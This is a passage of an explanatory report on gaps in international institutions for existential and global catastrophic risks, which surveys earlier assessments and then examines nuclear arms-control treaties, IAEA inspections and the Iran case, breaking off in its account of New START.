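# Gaps in international institutions for existential risk: which bodies cover which threats, and where none does

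## What counts as an existential risk, and what counts as covering one

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, large asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Any of these would cross borders, and there is no world government. States have divided the work among treaties and international organisations, most of which they set up for one kind of threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, the World Health Organization watches for disease outbreaks, and a United Nations convention deals with greenhouse gases. Nobody designed these arrangements as a single system, and they leave gaps. Finding the gaps requires first deciding which risks count as existential and how much a body must do about a risk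 to count as covering it.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The narrowest definition of existential risk covers only human extinction. The United States Code, as published on govinfo, defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and lists global catastrophic risk as a separate term. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research institute RAND, makes the same distinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale, without specifying a number of deaths.

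Philosophers who work on existential risk mostly favour a definition broader than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so the concern is premature extinction. She then lists outcomes that seem about as bad but leave people alive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) allows for such cases by defining existential risk as the risk of either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

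The broader definition is harder to apply, partly because people disagree about what humanity's potential consists of. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the usual wording "deeply ambiguous" for that reason. Greaves adds that permanence is hard to observe. Someone writing shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last forever or collapse in thirty years. A treaty body with orders to act once an existential catastrophe had occurred might therefore never know that it had. In practice, drafters write mandates (the tasks states formally give to international bodies) around hazards such as pathogens, warheads or gases.

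Global catastrophic risk is easier to define, because writers usually tie it to a share of the world's population. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses the common threshold of a risk that could plausibly kill 10% or more of the people alive, which today means over 800 million deaths. A 2016 report from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, used about the same figure but added events of "comparable impact", according to ScienceAlert. A HuffPost article on the same report says that the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in twenty and that the Black Death may have killed nearer one in six, so only the Black Death would meet the 10% threshold.

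The 10% threshold has no deep justification. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophic risk at 25% and call the 10% case "global decimation risk", while conceding that both thresholds are partly arbitrary. They meant 10% to mark a loss with a precedent and 25% a loss without one. The choice matters little for the study of institutions, since no treaty comes into force at a given death toll.

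A threshold based on deaths can also miss an existential catastrophe. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a lasting dystopia could arrive with little or no bloodshed. The usual practice is to treat global catastrophic risk as the wider class, with existential risks inside it, and to accept that a dystopia of this kind doesn't fit neatly.

Surveys of institutions usually cover the wider class of global catastrophes, which makes sense because lesser catastrophes are probably far more likely. An author on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell judged extinction much less probable than other global catastrophes for every risk he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI. That is one person's judgement, though he thought most people who care chiefly about extinction would agree.

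A smaller catastrophe could also grow into an existential one. The Global Priorities Project notes that no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so nobody knows how civilisation would respond to one that did. One disaster might set off others, and even a disaster from which people could recover might leave them less able to withstand the next. The Project takes no position on whether society would recover from all but the worst catastrophes.

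The most practical reason is that institutions do not sort threats by severity. If a pathogen threatened everyone, health officials would turn to the same agency that handles influenza. But a survey of the wider class can overstate coverage, because a body may have prepared only for moderate cases. The Global Priorities Project found that pandemic planners concentrated on modest outbreaks, mostly within one country. The tail risk, meaning the unlikely but most severe outcomes, therefore needs a separate check.

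### What each kind of institution can do

States have several tools for acting together, and these differ most in whom they bind.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. States can use treaties to ban a weapon, cap emissions or give inspectors a right of entry, but most arms treaties let a member leave after giving notice. If states accept a treaty's rules as customary law, those rules also apply to states that never signed it. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological agents in war.

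A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, is an organisation with its own members, budget and staff that works with the United Nations under a formal agreement. Its officials can collect data, set technical standards, advise governments and send experts. They can seldom order a government to do anything, and they depend on governments for most of their money. A treaty secretariat is an office that serves a single treaty. Its staff prepare meetings, gather members' reports and circulate papers, but they usually have no power to check whether the reports are true.

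Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. A majority can declare a principle, ask for a study or open negotiations on a treaty. On most matters, however, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, and a state that ignores one breaks no law. According to the United Nations Intellectual History Project's *The UN's Role in Global Governance*, such resolutions are "soft law", while treaties are "hard law", and much of the pressure to follow the resolutions comes from embarrassment. Officials or campaigners publicize what a government has failed to do, hoping to shame it into acting.

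The Security Council is the exception among UN bodies, because all member states have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. It can impose sanctions or authorise force. It can also make rules that bind every state, as it did in 2004 when it required them all to act against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. All five have nuclear weapons, so the Council cannot compel the states that could do some of the worst damage. Even when the five agree, the Council has limited means to act. The Charter provides for armed forces at its disposal, but the United Nations has never had standing forces and has to borrow troops for each operation.

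An expert network is a group of scientists, space agencies or laboratories that share data and methods, often without a treaty. Its members can monitor a hazard, calculate its course and issue warnings quickly because they don't need a vote. They have no authority over governments, and their work may stop if a large sponsor loses interest.

Most threats fall to some mixture of these. Scholars use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge.

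### Seven functions and seven gaps

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence against a catastrophe: preventing it from starting, responding before it reaches global scale, and being resilient enough to survive it once it has. These layers are a useful start for judging whether institutions cover a threat, but they are too coarse, since prevention alone may require scientists, lawyers and inspectors who work in different places and answer to different governments.

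More precisely, coverage is the extent to which existing bodies and treaties perform seven functions for a given threat. For an engineered pathogen, someone has to assess how likely it is and how bad it could be, make rules about who may create it, verify that laboratories follow the rules, and enforce them by meaningfully penalizing laboratories that don't. If a pathogen escapes anyway, someone has to warn the world and respond by containing the outbreak and treating the sick. Afterwards, the survivors have to recover by restoring food supplies, power and government.

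Verifying a weapons ban is specific to one kind of threat, but recovery is much less specialised. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) observes that an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so one plan for producing food without much sun would serve for all three. A survey organised by threat can easily miss this kind of work because nobody specialises in it.

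The political scientists Thomas Weiss and Ramesh Thakur set out the best-known typology of gaps, which has five types, in *Global Governance and the UN* (2010). A knowledge gap exists where people disagree about the nature or gravity of a problem, a normative gap where they disagree about how states should behave, and a policy gap where there is no agreed programme of action. An institutional gap exists where no suitable organisation is responsible for the policy, or where the organisation lacks members or resources. A compliance gap covers failures to implement, monitor or enforce policy. In a review of the book, Timothy Sisk considers compliance perhaps the most significant gap, because states can have weak incentives to comply, sanctions are sometimes ineffective, and military force is costly and risky.

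Weiss and Thakur wrote about all the work of the United Nations, including trade and human rights. For catastrophes, it helps to divide some of their categories further, especially the institutional gap. That category includes agencies that do not exist, agencies that crucial states have refused to join and agencies with no money, and each of these problems needs a different remedy. The table lists seven categories.

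| Gap | What is wrong | Nearest gap in Weiss and Thakur |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate gap | States have given the task to no body | Institutional |
| Rule gap | A body exists, but no binding rule addresses the dangerous conduct or the extreme case | Normative or policy |
| Membership gap | The rule exists, but the states that matter most are outside it | Institutional |
| Verification gap | The rule exists, but nobody has the power to check that states keep it | Compliance (monitoring) |
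| Enforcement gap | Inspectors or others can find breaches, but nothing effective follows | Compliance (enforcement) |
| Capacity gap | A body has the task, but lacks the money, staff or equipment | Institutional |
| Coordination gap | Several bodies each hold a part of the task, and nobody joins the parts | Institutional |

The knowledge gap has no row because it corresponds to a function, assessment. Where the gap is wide, nobody is assessing the threat well enough. The five headings also don't fit every threat or function. Compliance presupposes a rule and somebody who might break it, so it suits arms control but not volcanoes. Warning, response and recovery have no heading of their own, although they are most of the work for natural hazards.

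Gaps that earlier agreements had narrowed can also widen again when global governance retreats, as Thakur (2013) writes in his *Foreword* to *Norms of Protection*. A state may leave a treaty, or a budget may shrink, while the written mandate stays the same.

### Two short cases

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and a small office, the Implementation Support Unit, serves it. In a 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp counted three people in the office and found no verification system. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had inspectors, about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Three people can help run a conference, but they are too few to inspect the world's laboratories, and states have never given them the authority to try. The threat therefore has a mandate and a rule, but gaps in verification and capacity.

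Asteroid impacts are nearly the opposite case. No treaty deals with them, and most of the work falls to scientists at national space agencies and research institutes, who report to a UN committee on outer space. Rhodes and Kemp still judged the coverage good for finding and tracking asteroids, early warning, and research on how to deflect them. They found it limited for preparing for an impact and coping with the aftermath, and worried about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

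A useful account of coverage has to say who performs each function, with what money and powers, over which states, and up to what severity. Asking only whether a body exists gives the wrong answer for both biological weapons and asteroids. It makes biological weapons look better covered, although astronomers are far more likely to see an asteroid coming than the support unit is to find a secret weapons programme. It also doesn't show what is missing in either case.

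### Coverage and effectiveness

A threat may not be under control even when all seven functions are in place. Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident, a local disaster, to show how supervision can fail from within. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting nuclear technology, and officials moved back and forth between the regulator and the firms. On a chart of functions, the industry would have looked well covered. International bodies are open to the same problems, and they are also overseen by the governments they are supposed to oversee.

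A risk can also fall without any institution reducing it. The Global Priorities Project points out that a single powerful actor could divert an asteroid, while avoiding nuclear war takes cooperation from most or all countries, so some threats need institutions more than others. On climate change, Kemp and colleagues write that emissions may no longer follow the highest pathway scientists model, partly because of government policy and partly because the price of renewable energy, which no treaty set, has fallen.

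Effectiveness matters most, but it is very hard to measure for existential risks. Nobody can count human extinctions before and after a treaty, as a road safety regulator can count crashes before and after a new rule. The decades without a nuclear war are poor evidence about any one treaty, because luck and deterrence could also explain them. Coverage is easier to check, because anyone can look up whether a treaty provides for inspectors, which states have joined it and how many people its secretariat employs. Where a function is missing, somebody will have to improvise it if it turns out to be needed, though the gap does not prove that a catastrophe is coming.

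## What earlier surveys of the gaps found

Few people have tried to check coverage for every catastrophic threat at once. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote their survey in 2019, they knew of only a handful of earlier studies, most of which covered international law or the United Nations in broad outline. Other researchers and UN officials have since counted documents and surveyed opinion. The results agree fairly well on new technologies but poorly on asteroids.

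### A map of treaties and organisations

Rhodes and Kemp, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote their survey for the Global Challenges Foundation. They listed eight hazards, most of them taken from the Foundation's 2018 report. They added two "drivers", inequality and ecological collapse, because similar problems had contributed to the fall of past civilisations. The 2024 reprint still describes the institutions as they were in 2019.

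For each hazard they mapped the main treaties, organisations and expert networks, then summarised what these covered, where the gaps lay and which issues needed attention. They paid more attention to two-country agreements for nuclear weapons and to scientific networks for asteroids and volcanoes, because much of the work on those hazards happens through them. They called the maps "representative but not exhaustive". Exhaustive maps would have been hard to make, since one database of environmental treaties alone lists 1,300 agreements among several states and over 2,200 between pairs of states.

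The table shows how they graded the hazards. In it, solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, and a nuclear winter is the cold and dark that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

| Hazard | In place in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention; smaller arsenals, but still large enough for a nuclear winter | Preparing for a large war and responding to one |
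| Climate change | Wide coverage of science, emissions and adaptation | Extreme warming and abrupt changes |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad coverage of natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks | Verification for biological weapons; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Asteroid impact | Good tracking, warning and research on deflection | Preparing for an impact and its aftermath |
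| Advanced AI | Voluntary work by firms and researchers | Any direct international law |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding moratoriums and work programmes | Binding rules on research and use |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientists' networks for sharing data | A responsible organisation, common alert levels, preparedness |
| Unknown risks | Early efforts at foresight | Ways to spot new threats; general preparedness |

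Nuclear, climate and biological threats are covered by the most law and the most organisations, but Rhodes and Kemp judged the law inadequate in most cases, usually because nobody can enforce it. They found very little law and very few organisations covering advanced AI, geoengineering, super-eruptions and unknown risks.

States don't seem to have matched their effort to the likelihood of each disaster. Rhodes and Kemp estimated that super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand, yet they found the arrangements for volcanoes even more limited than those for asteroids.

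Their entries on response and recovery are the most worrying part of the survey. They concluded that for nuclear war, asteroids and super-eruptions, the world would have to rely on its general arrangements for disasters. The main ones are the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, a set of disaster-reduction goals for 2015 to 2030 that the General Assembly endorsed. Both deal mainly with natural hazards that fall well short of a global catastrophe, and governments did not design this system for any of the three threats.

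Rhodes and Kemp also found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophes or to foresee them. The heads of the UN agencies, who meet as the Chief Executives Board, were only considering whether to make more use of foresight.

The grades are the judgement of two people, and other specialists might grade some threats differently. Rhodes and Kemp also could not assess how far intelligence agencies share what they know about emerging risks. That could be an important omission, because a government might well learn of a secret weapons programme from an ally's spies before any international body did.

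### Counting mentions in UN documents

A simpler way to measure attention is to count how often a threat is mentioned. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library, a very large document collection, and found 97 mentions of existential risks. Of these, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war, and the other 30 covered all other threats and existential risk in general. They inferred that the other threats got too little attention, and urged member states to press for UN action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and super-eruptions.

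The count is decent evidence of what diplomats and officials talk about, and in what terms. Ninety-seven mentions is very few for such a large collection, so people at the UN evidently don't often discuss threats to human survival as such. This probably affects the agenda, because a delegate who has never heard anyone describe a volcano as a threat to civilisation is unlikely to propose a treaty about one.

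The number of mentions is much weaker evidence about coverage. A health official can write hundreds of pages on containing a pandemic without calling it existential. Boyd and Wilson cite nuclear war and near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that pass close to the planet) as threats the UN already tries to deal with, but they found few mentions of anything except nuclear war. Nor do frequent mentions show that a threat has been dealt with. Delegates have talked about nuclear war since the UN's earliest years, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Some of the 67 mentions may be complaints about that, but the total doesn't separate complaints from promises.

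### Asking people what they fear

The UN has also run two large opinion surveys. For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) questioned over 1,100 people in 136 countries between February and May 2024, including government officials, academics, business people, campaigners and UN staff. The organisers drew more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports, then cut the list to 28.

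Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to do serious harm by 2050 and how severe the harm would be, and the UN combined the two ratings into a score for importance. Respondents also rated how well international institutions could identify a risk, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. Risks that scored high for importance and low for preparedness became "global vulnerabilities", of which there were 11:

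- misinformation and disinformation;
- natural resource shortages, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and large-scale pollution;
- new pandemics, other biological risks and mass movements of people;
- cybersecurity breakdown, artificial intelligence and other frontier technologies, and the concentration of power through technology.

Neither large-scale war nor weapons of mass destruction was on the list of vulnerabilities, but the margins were too thin for this to be reassuring. War scored slightly higher than biological risks for importance (32.6 against 32.3), and both scored 4.3 for preparedness, yet only biological risks counted as a vulnerability. Preparedness scores for all 28 risks fell between 3.6 and 4.8 on the seven-point scale. Each respondent rated preparedness for just five randomly chosen risks, so each score rests on about 200 answers at most.

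The sample had weaknesses too. The organisers received 1,786 responses and discarded 675, mostly because people had left too much blank. Of the rest, 46% came from Europe and North America, and only 83 responses came from representatives of the UN's 193 member states.

A bigger problem is that the questions weren't specific to existential risk. The UN defined a global risk as anything that would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity, a far lower bar than killing a tenth of all people. The categories were also broad, grouping volcanoes with earthquakes and bad weather under natural hazards, and asteroids with solar storms under "space-based event".

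Space-based events came last of the 28 risks for preparedness, but Rhodes and Kemp thought asteroid tracking and warning were in good shape. Respondents may have had solar storms in mind, or may not have known about astronomers' work on tracking asteroids, but the survey results don't show why they answered as they did.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The United Nations published the second edition in September 2026, after surveying 1,300 people in 155 countries. They answered between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is a separate survey with a similar name and about as many respondents.

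The largest change concerned war. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents expected large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven years. War rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to strike. It rose less in the ranking by importance, from tenth to fourth, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. An allAfrica article says war now tops the experts' list of fears, but the UN's own summary still puts inaction on climate change first.

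By contrast, Segye Ilbo reports that new pandemics fell eight places in importance, to 20th, and biological risks fell eight places, to 19th. Both dropped out of the top ten in every region. The United Nations attributes the fall to a shift in attention six years after Covid-19, which seems right, since viruses are unlikely to have become much less dangerous in two years.

Respondents thought institutions were least prepared for technological threats. Xinhua reports that, out of 28 risks, technology-driven concentration of power ranked 22nd for preparedness, artificial intelligence and other frontier technologies 24th, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. Artificial intelligence and geoengineering have both slipped since the 2024 chart, where they were 21st and 22nd. But their 2024 scores were the same, to one decimal place, as that of the risk in 23rd, and when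 scores are that close, a small change in opinion can move a risk several places.

The survey also found that 86% of respondents considered funding for risk reduction insufficient, according to allAfrica. Most people who work on a problem will say it needs more money, so this result is less informative than it sounds. The 2024 survey instead asked people to choose at most two barriers to dealing with each risk. Inadequate funding came seventh, with 640 mentions, far behind weak governance or coordination (1,568) and lack of political consensus (1,388). If those answers are right, extra money alone would leave the main obstacles in place.

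### Choosing from 302 hazards

Both UN surveys covered risks in general. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) examines which hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction prepared the note with the International Science Council, an organisation of scientific bodies, and published it. The note's starting point was a catalogue of 302 hazards that the two organisations had already compiled to guide disaster planning.

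They reviewed the academic literature, consulted experts twice and surveyed specialists in groups linked to the UN office. They used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate, and they dropped any hazard with fewer than five answers. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict said it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no.

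The ten hazards with the most agreement were armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms and volcanic gases. Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue omitted climate change and artificial intelligence, and the authors added both as forces that could create or worsen other hazards. The catalogue was meant to guide disaster planning, so omitting two of the usual candidates for existential catastrophe was a gap in assessment, the most basic of the seven functions.

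The top ten is less reliable. It includes algal blooms but not asteroids, although the catalogue covers near-Earth objects, and it's hard to believe that toxic algae are the greater threat to civilisation. The method measured agreement that a hazard could escalate, and people can agree on that while thinking escalation very unlikely. A hazard needed only five answers, so a few like-minded specialists could also put one near the top. Stauffer and colleagues present the list as a basis for finding what such hazards have in common, and do not claim that it is complete or in order of importance.

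The note concluded that governments and international bodies prepare for events of known frequency and manageable severity, and that these arrangements are unfit for the worst cases. Rhodes and Kemp had said much the same about the Sendai Framework. The two studies' agreement lends this conclusion some support, but they are not fully independent, since two of the note's seven authors came from the same Cambridge centre as Rhodes and Kemp.

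### Which findings to trust, and which to recheck

The map by Rhodes and Kemp is the best of this evidence for judging coverage, because it lists the treaties and organisations behind each grade. A poll of 1,300 people can't establish facts such as whether a treaty has inspectors. Where the sources conflict, as they do on asteroids, the map deserves more weight.

The polls are better evidence of what governments may be willing to do next. allAfrica reports a warning in the 2026 report that issues that get less attention often lose funding. If so, the fall of pandemics in the rankings could lead to a capacity gap within a few years, regardless of what the treaties require. The polls also lend the map some support where the two agree. Rhodes and Kemp found no direct international law on advanced AI or geoengineering, and seven years later a much larger and more varied group ranked both near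 the bottom for preparedness.

Several of the 2019 findings, however, are now old enough to need rechecking, starting with those on artificial intelligence. Rhodes and Kemp relied on a 2017 survey that found 45 projects trying to build highly capable AI, only 15 of which did safety research. At the time, France and Canada were still promoting an international panel on AI. The pandemic findings predate Covid-19. The nuclear grade depended heavily on bilateral agreements, which can lapse or lose a party. Rhodes and Kemp also called the Paris Agreement's method of raising national climate pledges unproven, but it has now been in use for several more years.

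The lack of a central coordinator should also be re-examined, because the UN's first *Global Risk Report* committed the organization to finishing, by December 2025, standard procedures for anticipating and responding to "complex global shocks". Such procedures fall well short of a body with its own powers, but Rhodes and Kemp found neither in 2019.

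## Nuclear weapons: the treaties, the inspectors and what they leave out

Several of the nuclear agreements that Rhodes and Kemp mapped in 2019 were between the United States and Russia, and the last one limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five permanent members of the Security Council, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that these states had about 12,241 warheads in January 2025, some 90% of them American or Russian (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). In November 2026 the president of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, put the total above 12,000 and expected it to grow (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026).

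No single body is responsible for preventing nuclear war. One agency inspects civilian nuclear material, another monitors for test explosions, and the Security Council is supposed to deal with states that cheat. Until recently, the two largest nuclear powers also inspected each other.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the states with weapons promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The same five hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. The treaty sets no deadline for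 them to disarm, and no institution is responsible for checking their progress.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't bind them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon three years later. To leave, a member must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Members review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so one government can block it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement, although its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, went through four drafts and negotiators kept removing contested passages. Geo News reports that they dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate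 new limits on their arsenals. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that a single regional issue also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the treaty had never before had three failed reviews in a row.

Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure did not change anyone's legal duties, however, and a successful conference would probably not have cut any arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), the five nuclear-weapon states had already kept meaningful new steps on disarmament out of the draft. The damage is likely to be slower. Other governments accepted inspections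 partly in exchange for a promise of disarmament, and they have less reason to put up with inspections if that promise is never kept.

### How inspectors check nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium because every nuclear weapon requires one or the other.

A state without nuclear weapons first declares all its nuclear material and every facility that holds any. Facility operators record what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies and cylinders, weigh some of them, and take samples to measure how enriched the uranium is. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the figures don't match, the state has to explain why.

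The agency measures risk in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material a state could make into one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction). Inspectors time their visits to discover a missing significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon. They check the most dangerous material about once a month.

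Accounting of this kind works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member under ordinary safeguards, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's members responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice and lets them collect dust samples that could reveal undeclared work. Joining is voluntary. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

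Inspection rules are much looser for states with nuclear weapons. Each of the five recognised powers has a voluntary agreement under which it offers a list of civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. Inspectors have no access to their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspections only at particular facilities, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009.

### Iran and the Security Council

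Iran is the hardest current test of the system. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of a confidential IAEA report, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and a few days later Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for new inspections, but in November Iran declared that agreement over.

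A second war began in February 2026, and inspectors have still not seen the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 42 kg of that uranium is enough for one weapon if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check. Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

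The IAEA can't verify Iran's stockpile, but that doesn't prove that anyone has diverted it or that Iran is building a bomb. Iran says that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat of attack (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). That objection has some force because both wars included strikes on nuclear facilities, but the IAEA maintains that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Other governments may conclude that declaring a facility to inspectors does not protect it from bombing and might help an attacker find it.

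IAEA inspectors can report a breach, but only the Security Council can impose penalties that bind every state. The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Council three times, then voted to do so on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

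Governments once found a way around the veto. When the Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it agreed that the old sanctions would return if a party to the deal complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China deny that the sanctions are legally back in force, which makes them harder to apply. Iran hasn't readmitted inspectors to the bombed sites.

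The Council has also lost some of its ability to watch North Korea. It imposed sanctions after the country's nuclear tests, and a panel of experts reported on who was evading them. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024, so the sanctions remain without independent UN experts to monitor them.

### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Most countries have ratified it, but it can't come into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all done so, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying; India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

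The treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world. Seismometers detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-frequency sound in the air. These can locate an explosion but can't always show whether it was nuclear, so other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

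But the organisation cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. This limit matters most for very small explosions, which the instruments may miss or fail to identify. American officials have accused both Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, and both deny it.

The major powers may be moving back towards open testing. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and President Putin then told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian ones. In May 2026 Geo News quoted Héloïse Fayet, of the French Institute of International Relations, describing a return to testing by Russia, China and the United States as a risk. At that point the last confirmed nuclear explosion was North Korea's, in 2017. The network would very probably detect a full-sized explosion by any of the three, but no treaty in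 force bans them from testing underground.

### The Prohibition Treaty

Some governments grew tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm and negotiated a complete ban, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. It outlaws developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires members to help victims and clean up contaminated land, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). UA.News reports that the treaty has 75 member states and that another 26 have signed but not ratified it.

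None of the 75 states in the treaty has nuclear weapons, so it mostly forbids weapons to states that had already given them up under the NPT. This is a very clear membership gap. Supporters answer that a ban can make a weapon shameful even for countries that never sign, as they hope happened with landmines. That may prove true over several decades, but the size of the arsenals shows no sign of it yet.

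The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) opened in New York on 30 November 2026, for five days, and members planned to agree on a five-year action plan. The treaty leaves its members to designate an authority to check that a country that joins has destroyed its weapons, but at the conference they were still calling for progress on a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The need for one isn't urgent while no nuclear-armed state wants to join, but a government thinking of disarming would want to know who would inspect its rivals.

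### The end of New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons ready for use, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, told each other when they moved missiles, and could each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. An American inspector could pick a Russian missile and count the warheads on it.

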